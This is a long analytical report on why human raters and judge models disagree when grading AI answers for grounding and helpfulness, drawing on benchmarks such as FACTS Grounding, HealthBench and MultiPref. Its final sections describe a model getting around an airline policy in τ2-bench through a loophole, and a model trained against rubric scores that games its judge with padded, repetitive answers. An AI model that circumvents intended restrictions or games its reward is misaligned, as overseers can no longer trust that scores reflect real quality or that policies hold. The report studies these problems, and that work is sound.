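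Raters can still disagree about the out-dependent category. Ding and colleagues count knowledge of language as part of reading the document, so a sentence is out-dependent only if checking it requires knowledge of the world. But sports writers use "green jacket" almost as a name for the Masters title, and a rater who treats the phrase as vocabulary would call the sentence implicitly supported.

The category also combines two uses of outside knowledge that a rubric may want to separate. The fact about green jackets explains something in the document. If the summary had added that Augusta is in Georgia, the claim itself would have come from outside knowledge, yet the definition gives both sentences the same label. A rubric could pass a claim when the outside fact only explains the source's wording, and fail it when the claim comes entirely from outside the source. Under that rule, a summary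 could turn "the 46th year of the Booker Prize" into "the 2014 Booker Prize", but it couldn't add the winner's birthplace.

Ding and colleagues don't report how often their two annotators agreed. Both were graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI, and a second annotator reviewed each label. The final labels are probably careful, but they don't show whether two new raters would pick out the same 9% of sentences. Judge models were bad at identifying these out-dependent sentences. When GPT-5 missed one, it usually labelled it as supported, even with the definitions and relevant web pages in its instructions. If a rubric forbids outside knowledge, its writers can't rely on a judge model to notice when a verdict depends on it.

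### Hedges, numbers, dates and conflicting sources

Ding and colleagues allow a sentence to be less certain than the document, but not more certain. For example, the summary "The drug may reduce pain" passes if the report says that the drug reduces pain, but "The drug reduces pain" fails if the report says only that it may.

Their rule for quotations is more doubtful. A summary may repeat a statement as fact if the document names the person or body behind it, but must convey uncertainty if the source is anonymous. One of their documents reports that Turkey and Russia gave different accounts of where a Russian jet was when Turkey shot it down. The rule seems to let a summary present Russia's account as fact because the article names Russia. Under the "according to" test, a rater would probably fail that summary, because the article reports the account only as Russia's claim. A rubric should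 require an answer to keep the attribution wherever the source reports a dispute.

A rubric also needs a rule for rounding. Rashkin and colleagues instruct raters to fail answers that change "only slight details", and a literal rater could fail "about 200 minutes" for a film that lasts 201, which few users would want. A rubric could instead let raters accept any number that results from rounding the source's figure to the precision of the answer. They would then accept 200 minutes for this film but not 205. Limits and deadlines should be exceptions, because a customer who relies on a rounded deadline may miss the real one.

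Words like "last" and "current" add claims about time that raters easily overlook. The document about the chemical plant mentions an explosion in July 2013, and a summary calls it the last one, which would be false if another had happened since. In an earlier benchmark, FaithBench, two of three annotators marked this sentence "questionable", a label for cases on which people might disagree. Ding and colleagues label it "out-dependent" because a rater would need other sources to check whether there was a later explosion.

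Existing definitions are least helpful when sources conflict with each other. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether a source is correct, and Jacovi and colleagues require answers to follow the document even where it conflicts with outside knowledge, but neither rule covers two sources that disagree. Ding and colleagues removed documents that contradict themselves, which under their definitions would both support and contradict the same claim. A rubric can rank the sources, for example by date, or pass only answers that report the conflict. Raters will agree more with either rule than with none, but choosing between them requires knowing what the answers are for.

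### Strictness in judge instructions

FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, avoids many of these decisions by limiting its tasks. Each of its 1,719 requests comes with a document, and the answer must rely on that document alone. The designers left out requests that require expert knowledge, mathematics, complex reasoning or guesses about an author's intentions. They also disqualify answers that evade the question, because an answer like "The company faced challenges" is easy to support but gives the user almost no information.

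Judge models decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven sets of instructions on 402 answers that people had already labelled. Two nearly identical sets tell the judge to label each sentence and give a reason. One of them also tells the judge to be "very strict" and use no world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", and it requires excerpts that fully support a sentence.

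| Judge | Unsupported answers it passed: ordinary | Strict | Supported answers it failed: ordinary | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 32% | 12% | 17% |

Every judge rejected more unsupported answers under the strict wording, but a few more good answers also failed. The judges still differed in how strict they were, with Gemini passing 56% of the unsupported answers and GPT-4o passing 32% under the same strict instructions. The vague term "truly trivial" may be part of the reason, since each judge has to interpret it.

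A single overall verdict was much worse. When GPT-4o judged each answer as a whole, it passed 94% of the unsupported answers. It still matched the human label 85% of the time, but this raw agreement was misleading because most answers in the sample were well supported.

The benchmark averages the verdicts of three judges, each given the instructions that suited it best. On the public requests, the judges scored Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers at 90%, 84% and 76%. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one judge and reduces the effect of the judges' tendency to favour their own answers, which added about three percentage points. But it does not show which of the three standards is right.

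All three judges date from 2024. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark that keeps the same requests and updates the judges. Better judges should make fewer mistakes, but they may also be stricter or more lenient than the old ones. As with a revised rubric, both panels would have to grade the same answers before anyone could compare scores across versions.

### Partial support

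Some rubrics add a middle level between supported and unsupported. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares human judges with GPT-4o on such a scale, using answers from systems tested at TREC 2024, part of a series of evaluations for search technology. The systems looked up passages and cited them after each sentence. The judges decided whether the first cited passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.

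People working from scratch chose the same level of support as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. For another 4,165 pairs, people saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, and the match rose to 72%. The published label counts imply a kappa of about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with the label in view. The increase doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because people tend to accept a label suggested to them, and the two sets of pairs came from different topics.

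Much of the disagreement concerned the middle level, "partial support", which people working from scratch chose for 25% of pairs and GPT-4o chose for 36%. People chose "no support" almost twice as often as the model did. For example, one sentence claims that Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" in her choice of partners, and the cited passage quotes someone who calls her "way less naive" after a break-up. The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support".

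The definitions make such splits likely. "Partial support" covers both a sentence with one small unsupported detail and a sentence that shares only one fact with the passage. "No support" describes a passage that is "completely irrelevant" and supports nothing, so no level covers a passage that is relevant but supports nothing.

Another person then regraded 537 of the disputed pairs. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original human judge about a third of the time, and chose a third answer for the rest. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that a judge model could replace people for this task, but the evidence comes from only one person, whose kappa with GPT-4o was below 0.3 on these pairs. On the disputed pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, the original judges chose "no support" 47% of the time, and the person who regraded them chose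 "full support" 50% of the time.

Some of these differences were mistakes. People missed statements in the middle of a passage or relied on what they remembered about the topic, while GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. A rubric could reduce the rest by dropping the middle level and having raters mark each claim as supported or not. A program would then calculate the share of supported claims. Raters would still have to agree on how to divide an answer into claims, so the rubric should list the claims or have one person split every answer before grading.

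Raters who agree on every label still need a rule for combining the labels into a score. For example, an answer might have three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. If partial support counts as half, the answer scores 0.75 averaged over its citations and 0.5 averaged over its sentences. Thakur and colleagues report both averages because the first penalizes bad citations and the second also penalizes missing ones.

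### Supported or true?

A claim can be true without support from the source. In one of the datasets that Rashkin and colleagues checked, a reference answer describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a song from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source names the musical but not the year, so the answer fails, although the year is right. Only 54% of the human-written news summaries that annotators could understand passed, in part because journalists had added facts that readers of the article would already know.

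Whether an answer that is true but not supported by its sources should fail depends on the purpose of the test. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants nothing from outside it, while someone who asks a trivia question just wants the right answer. The word "hallucination" covers both false and unsupported content, so it is easy to write a rubric for one and use it to measure the other.

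Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice matters. They collected 900 answers by three small language models to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. A human annotator flagged an answer if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim, looking up facts where necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

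Seven judge models then graded the answers under different instructions. Under one set, they had to flag any claim that the reference didn't support. Under another, a claim absent from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false. Suppose the reference answer for the colour of a clear sky is "Blue", and a model answers, "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." The extra detail fails under the first rule but passes under the second. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" fails under both because the date is false.

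The table gives the range of each judge's kappa with the human labels across the three models' answers.

| Judge | Support rule | Correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

For one model's 300 answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 under the support rule, while the human annotator had flagged 153. A reference of one or two words supports very little, so a judge that follows the support rule literally has to flag nearly everything, and the high count doesn't make GPT-5.4 a poor judge. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed its verdicts, perhaps because it already interpreted "not supported" as close to "false". No human graded the answers under the support rule, so we can't tell from the study which judge applied it better. But two leading models can interpret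 the same short definition very differently, and a more explicit definition brings their verdicts closer.

The change of rule caused most of the improvement. When the researchers kept the same rule and changed only the layout and detail of GPT-5-mini's instructions, its agreement with the human labels barely changed. Disagreement also rose with answer length. Under the correctness rule, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of the shortest answers and 18–19% of the longest complete ones, as expected if each extra claim is another chance to differ.

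Other researchers reduce disagreement before grading begins. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. One of its two datasets has 4,000 questions, each with an expert-verified reference answer. For the other, Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, reviewed 1,500 questions and removed those that were ambiguous or asked for an opinion. Every remaining question has a verified source for its answer.

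Raters should find such questions easier than the open-ended requests at TREC, because they can compare each answer with one settled fact. But as with filtered criteria, high agreement on the remaining questions may not carry over to ordinary use. Even with a verified reference answer, rubric writers still have to decide how to grade extra details. If a response answers the main question correctly but adds an invented fact, Alansari and Luqman class the response as not hallucinated and record the invented fact separately as a partial hallucination, while Valjakka and colleagues would flag the whole answer.

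### What a grounding rubric can settle by rule

For a test of whether answers stay within their sources, a rubric could replace "The source supports every claim in the answer" with these instructions:

- Rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, using only the question and the earlier conversation. Read dates as of the time of the answer.
- Check each claim in the sentence, then the sentence as a whole. One unsupported claim fails the answer. Greetings, questions and offers of help need no support, but opinions do.
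- Accept arithmetic on the source's figures, and accept rounding except for limits and deadlines.
- Accept an outside fact only if it explains the source's wording, and cite a page that confirms it. Fail any other claim that the source doesn't support, even if it is true.
- Fail a claim that is more certain than the source, or that presents one side of a dispute as fact.
- If sources conflict, pass the answer only if it reports the conflict.

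A rubric could reasonably reverse any of these rules. For example, a test of factual correctness would accept true additions that the sources don't contain, and a chatbot's owner might exempt opinions. Raters can apply either version consistently if the rubric states which one to use.

Rules help less when raters must decide whether one statement follows from another. In the TREC study, one sentence describes Taylor Swift's relationship at age 20 with a 17-year-old as "controversial" because of the age difference. The cited passage describes it as "possibly illegal in many states". The human judge rated this as full support, while GPT-4o rated it as partial support. Thakur and colleagues side with the human, but a reader could object that something may be illegal without being controversial. The rubric could add a ruling on these two phrases, but it wouldn't cover the different phrases in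 the next answer. Raters also have to judge whether a familiar phrase is vocabulary or outside knowledge, and whether accurate statements combine to give a false impression.

Only some sentences require such judgments, so people don't have to check everything with equal care. In the study by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages classed more than 60% of sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinations. Where that error rate is acceptable, a judge model can approve sentences that closely paraphrase a source and leave those that draw inferences from it to two human raters, who record their reasons when they disagree.

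## Grading whether an answer is helpful

A rater judging helpfulness has to compare the answer with what the user needed, which, unlike the source used to check grounding, often isn't written down. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and mental alertness may be enough for a healthy student but could mislead someone with high blood pressure. A rater who sees only the question has to imagine who asked it, and two raters may imagine different people.

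Two raters can disagree about whether an answer is helpful even when they have the same facts about the user. Suppose both know that the user has high blood pressure. One wants the answer to cover every risk, so she sees "Ask your doctor first" as necessary caution. The other thinks the user will stop reading after three sentences, so he sees it as padding. No definition of "helpful" settles how many extra sentences a warning is worth. A rubric can supply missing facts about the user, but to resolve a difference like this, its writer has to choose one of the two views.

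Questions of this kind are common in tests of language models. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 questions from five widely used collections. It labelled 76% as open to many detailed answers, 19% as matters of opinion and 18% as missing essential information. Some questions fell into more than one group. Only 27% called for a short, specific answer.

### Why raters prefer different answers

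*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the causes of disagreement in two collections of paired answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the overall helpfulness of each answer in 12,000 pairs. After the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded what seemed to divide the raters. A disagreement could have several causes, and the table leaves out two that were rare in both collections.

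| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

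Length came first in both. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. A rubric could settle many of these disagreements by stating how much detail the user wants.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, with taste or vague requests influencing over 75% of disagreements. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers, and three of them who labelled the same pairs agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A large difference in length between two answers doesn't prove that raters disagreed because of it, or that they would make the same choices a week later. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes the same difficulty in telling a difference of opinion from low confidence or poor work. The researchers tracked raters' mouse movements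 to see what they read, and found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more, which is some evidence against carelessness as the main cause.

Judge models' verdicts don't reflect these disagreements between people, as with the conflicting criteria in TradeoffBench. In MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a preference (73.1%). For vague requests, judges gave an average of 8.48 out of ten to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user which one they meant. Either approach can be reasonable, so a rubric should state whether a clarifying question counts as help.

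### Telling raters who the user is

Malaviya and colleagues tested giving raters more context about the user. For each vague question, language models wrote follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." One group of raters saw only the original question when comparing two models' answers. Another group compared the same answers but also saw the follow-up questions and answers. The researchers measured agreement as the average share of raters who chose the most popular verdict.

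| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | Judge models, no context | Judge models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

All three gains for judge models were statistically significant, but none of the gains for people were. People also agreed only weakly, with or without the context, once chance is taken into account. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if they chose at random among the two answers and a tie.

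Raters agreed more, at 77–83%, when one answer met more of the user's stated needs than the other. Context seems to help by giving raters something to check. If both answers meet every stated need equally well, raters still have to rely on their own preferences.

Context about the user also changed which model won. Without it, judge models chose Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When the judge models saw the same answers along with the context, they chose GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. Human raters who saw the context with those answers still favoured Gemini. They switched to GPT-4o only when Gemini and GPT-4o had also received the context and tailored their answers to it.

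A rubric for a question about coffee could begin, "The user is an adult with high blood pressure and no medical training. They drink four cups a day and want a short answer, in plain language, about whether to cut down." Raters should then agree to fail a technical lecture or an answer that ignores blood pressure. They could still disagree about whether the answer needs to tell the user to see a doctor.

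Telling raters to "judge from the user's perspective" helps much less, because they still have to guess what that perspective is, and a transcript doesn't show everything the user knew or wanted. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) reports a test with 100 conversations between users and an assistant for manual tasks. The sample had 20 conversations at each of the users' own ratings from 1 to 5, so those ratings averaged 3.0. Three outside annotators told to rate from the user's perspective averaged 2.7. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), agreement among outside raters (alpha) was only 0.28 for user satisfaction and 0.27 for perceived usefulness.

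### When the missing fact makes an answer unsafe

Raters who know nothing about the user can also agree on the wrong verdict. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score health and financial advice for safety from 1 to 7. When the judge had no information about the user, the advice scored about 5 ("safe"). When it read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, with problems such as heavy debt, isolation or chronic illness, the same advice scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

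*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found a similar effect in real conversations from four countries. A judge model rated 1.35 to 1.64 times as many conversations high-risk when it had the user's health background. Of 1,757 conversations with a perfect score, it rated 11.4% high-risk once it had the background. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because both studies rely on judge models, but a doctor would also give different advice to different patients.

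Failing an assistant for ignoring a fact it never received may seem unfair. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts to the user's message, chosen either by what users said they would disclose or by what professionals thought mattered for safety. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the scores with and without a profile. Test designers can avoid the unfairness by giving the assistant the same facts as the rater. If that would make the test unrealistic, the rubric can pass any answer that asks for the missing fact or covers it with a condition such as "unless you have high blood pressure".

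### HealthBench and its disputed cases

The best evidence on how much missing information matters comes from HealthBench, the test of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which a physician decided whether an AI response met a single criterion. The judgments came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations.

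The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of the responses, and two people passing responses at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore roughly 0.37, which is low for experts applying written yes-or-no criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in verdicts came from different sources. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4%, which means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, because some criteria are much harder for AI responses to meet than others. But it accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the measure, so knowing the criterion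 does little to predict whether two physicians will disagree.

Criteria that called for more value judgments produced slightly more disagreement, but differences in wording and response length together explained only about 1% of it. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that better rubrics alone will not remove the limit on agreement. Their data don't show how much a better rubric could help, though, because all 34 criteria came from one project and were specific enough for physicians to answer yes or no. The differences in clarity among them are probably smaller than the difference between "The answer is helpful" and a criterion that names a required fact.

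Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
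| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that doctors disagreed about a response were 2.55 times as high when there was reducible uncertainty as when there was none. Irreducible uncertainty, where the evidence itself is weak, left the odds almost unchanged, at 1.01 times. This is probably because doctors can agree that a response should admit the uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently.

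This supports describing the user, but not as a complete solution. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the researchers didn't test whether adding the missing facts would make physicians agree more. The criteria may also explain part of the difference. Incomplete questions call for criteria such as whether the response asks for more information, and criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%.

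### What the 81.8% residual contains

Accounting for the physician and the criterion leaves 81.8% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to two kinds of noise, using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise is a physician's stable reaction to a particular case, such as worrying more than colleagues about a missing warning. Occasion noise is variation within one physician, who might grade the same case differently on another day.

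Their model has no separate term for the response, so the residual must also contain differences between responses that physicians agree on, such as when they all say one response meets a criterion and another doesn't. The size of this part can be roughly estimated from their figures. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, and for pass-or-fail verdicts the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same response makes up about 60% of all variation in verdicts, and more than a quarter of the residual reflects differences between responses that physicians agree on. The residual's 81.8% share of the variance is therefore not the share of verdicts that physicians dispute, or the share that no rubric can fix.

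The noise can't be divided any further, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that if HealthBench's physicians were similar, occasion noise (a physician's inconsistency with their own earlier grade) could make up 20–40% of the residual. Also, 94.1% of cases have exactly two raters, which is too few to show how opinion is divided. If 90% of all physicians would pass a response, two chosen at random would still disagree 18% of the time, and their disagreement would look the same as one over a response that half the profession would fail.

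HealthBench can't settle whether disagreement between raters reflects different values or error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences between preference raters express the diversity of human values and are not errors. Some surely do, but people are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied among items on the same theme. Most people were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad raters to remove. A disagreement is better evidence of different values if both raters give the same verdicts again later and their reasons show that they read the criterion the same way.

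How often raters disagree also depends on the answers they grade. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 38.5% of cases involving the weakest responses but only 1.9% of those involving responses that nearly always passed. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because when nearly all verdicts are passes, few can conflict. But the pattern may help explain why Rao and Callison-Burch found a weighted kappa of 0.78 for helpfulness between two sets of labels on 50 of their invented chatbot conversations. Those conversations ranged from excellent to poor, so many were probably easy to grade.

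### The MultiPref audit

Raters might disagree about which answer is better because they weigh the answers' qualities differently or because they judge those qualities differently. MultiPref lets researchers separate these causes because its raters compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. Pan and colleagues tried to predict each rater's overall choice from the three criterion scores, using their rule for rubrics without weights, which picks an answer if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

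They compared two versions of this prediction on the same 2,707 overall choices. The rule contradicted the rater's choice 16 times (0.6%) when it used the rater's own criterion scores, and 780 times (28.8%) when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Averaging did not cause the difference, because in a further test on 2,175 choices, using a single other rater's scores instead of the rater's own also raised the mismatch rate by about 29 percentage points.

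In these comparisons, raters using the same rule to combine the criteria still reached different verdicts. They disagreed about which answer was more helpful, truthful or harmless, so agreeing on weights wouldn't have helped. Weights matter more in comparisons where a rater's scores or the peers' scores conflict, which the test excludes.

The 0.6% rate may also look better than it should, because the same person gave both the criterion scores and the overall choice. The scores may partly restate the overall preference, which is the halo effect that Humphry and Heldsinger tested for in essay marking. If so, the audit mainly shows that people prefer different answers. Either way, one rater's helpfulness scores are a poor substitute for another's.

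Raters can agree more closely when a rubric asks a narrow question about what an answer does than when it asks whether the answer is better. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two people judged whether questions that an AI agent might ask its user reached a need the user hadn't stated. They agreed on 87.8% of items, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.76. Two model raters had an agreement of 0.88 on which of two questions reached further beyond the user's request, but only 0.56 on which was the better one to ask next.

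Forcing raters to choose one winning answer may exaggerate how much they disagree. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Malaysian raters accepted or rejected each of three answers separately. Of the 107 questions, 79% had at least two answers that most raters accepted, but raters who accepted answers at random at the same overall rate would have produced about the same percentage.

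### General and task-specific rubrics

A general rubric applies the same criteria to every question, so its scores seem comparable across topics and raters can reward unexpected kinds of good answers. But the scores don't show what each rater was looking for. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), chatbots with different personas gave emotional support and received similar ratings for helpfulness and desirability, although annotators who looked for specific behaviours found clear differences between them. A rubric needs a specific criterion to measure whether a chatbot simply endorses whatever a distressed user believes.

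A task-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one question must contain. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a Google study of questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity, replaced rating scales with a few yes-or-no questions targeted at each case. Experts and non-experts agreed more than they did when using the scales, and grading took about half as long.

Whoever writes a task-specific rubric has to work out what the user needs, and may do it badly. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics written by people with rubrics generated by a Gemini model. People choosing the better of two answers matched the reference verdict 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with the generated ones. A Gemini judge matched it 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Guessing would score 50%, so the generated rubrics were of little use despite being specific.

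*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines one part of helpfulness, whether a medical answer leaves out something the patient needs. Judge models graded answers with a general three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist for each question. A statistic called AUC measured how well the scores separated answers that clinicians considered complete from those they considered incomplete. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

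AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and the more detailed rubrics were not clearly better. They mainly changed how many answers the judges failed. On one set of 540 answers, GPT-5 Mini failed 52% of the incomplete ones with the general scale and all of them with the checklists. But only 34% of the answers it failed with the checklists were incomplete, the same share as in the whole set, so it must have failed nearly every answer. Language models wrote those checklists. Clinicians wrote the checklists for the other set, but the clinicians' verdicts in the study came from those same checklists, so that set couldn't provide a fair test.

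Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't explain when to stop exercising or which conditions make lifting unsafe. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the answer would have left out the clinician's warning. But the study compares judges only with clinicians, so it doesn't show how often two clinicians would name the same omission.

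Detailed criteria can also give a false impression that the judge is applying them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier that predicted a judge model's verdicts better than chance from the text of HealthBench criteria, without the answers. This needn't be a fault, since most answers will fail a criterion that demands an obscure fact. More worryingly, when they had a model write one response that met a criterion and one that violated it, the judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the response, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases with one model's responses and 32.2% with another's. The judge was a small model from 2024, so stronger judges may do much better, and some of the reversed texts may have been faulty. The test is cheap enough to run on any judge before trusting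 its verdicts.

Even with a good judge and good criteria, a task-specific rubric can hide disagreement about what the user needs. If the clinician in the weightlifting case had written the checklist, every rater would have looked for the warning about falling weights. Their agreement would have been high whether or not other clinicians considered that warning essential. To check for such disagreement, two experts can independently write criteria for the same questions, and raters can grade the same answers with both lists. If the lists lead to different verdicts, the experts disagree about what makes an answer helpful, even if raters apply each list consistently.

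## What exact wording costs, and how to record disagreement that remains

Any exact wording can make raters agree on the wrong verdict, as a checklist does when it demands an unnecessary warning. Suppose someone replaces "concise" in a rubric with "500 words or fewer" to end arguments about which answers are concise. The arguments stop, but a rambling 480-word answer now passes when one sentence would have been enough, and a 520-word answer to a hard legal question fails even if every word is necessary.

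Agreement can therefore rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that raters who judge conciseness for themselves give the verdict the author would want on 85% of answers, and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them will agree on 74.5% of answers (0.85² + 0.15²). If the word limit gives the right verdict on only 75%, it raises agreement to 100% but lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Adding raters widens the accuracy gap. A majority of three people who judge for themselves will be right about 94% of the time, while three people who count words will still be right 75% of the time, because the rubric requires them all to make the same errors. Real raters who judge for themselves share some mistakes, so taking a majority improves their accuracy less than this, but it can still correct some errors.

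Agreement statistics can't detect this problem. The rubric's author has to compare verdicts made under the new wording with verdicts that don't depend on it, for example by asking a few people who know the criterion's purpose to grade 50 answers without seeing the word limit. This is worth the effort because edits can raise agreement among judge models without bringing their verdicts closer to people's, as Han and Kim's did.

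### A solution the test did not expect

An exact criterion can also reject a good answer that its author did not anticipate. τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes a scenario in which a distressed airline customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbids flight changes on these bookings, so the expected response is a refusal. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model found that the policy lets all customers change cabin, including those in basic economy, and allows flight changes in the higher cabins. The model proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which the test marked as a failure.

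Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement and describes it as better for the user in its guide to evaluations. But its safety report calls the behaviour "loophole exploitation", in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that clever ways around a restriction could count as cheating in other contexts.

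Whether the test was wrong depends on what the airline wanted. If it sells inflexible tickets so that people who want flexibility pay more, the upgrade fits that goal, because the customer pays the difference. If it wants no changes to these bookings by any route, the model got around the policy. The policy's text supported the model's reading, but the test accepted only the stricter one.

So the case is weaker evidence against precision than it seems. When Anthropic added that the policy was meant to prevent every path to a change, the model stopped using the loophole. More explicit wording solved the problem, but someone had to see the loophole before knowing what to write. Until then, the best protection is for people to read a sample of failed answers and flag any that violate a criterion's wording but serve its purpose. Their scores can stand until the rubric's author has ruled on them.

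### Training a model against a rubric

Unforeseen answers become much more common when developers train a model on a rubric's scores. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a judge model grades each one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Training makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely, so over many rounds the model comes to produce whatever earns points.

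*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of a judge's score that comes from features unrelated to quality, such as length. Reward hacking occurs when training keeps raising that part of the score while true quality stalls or falls.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's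 score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the model was filling its science answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the maximum length.

The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong about how good the answers were. But if it were only stricter by a fixed amount, its curve would be lower throughout and wouldn't fall while the other curve kept rising.

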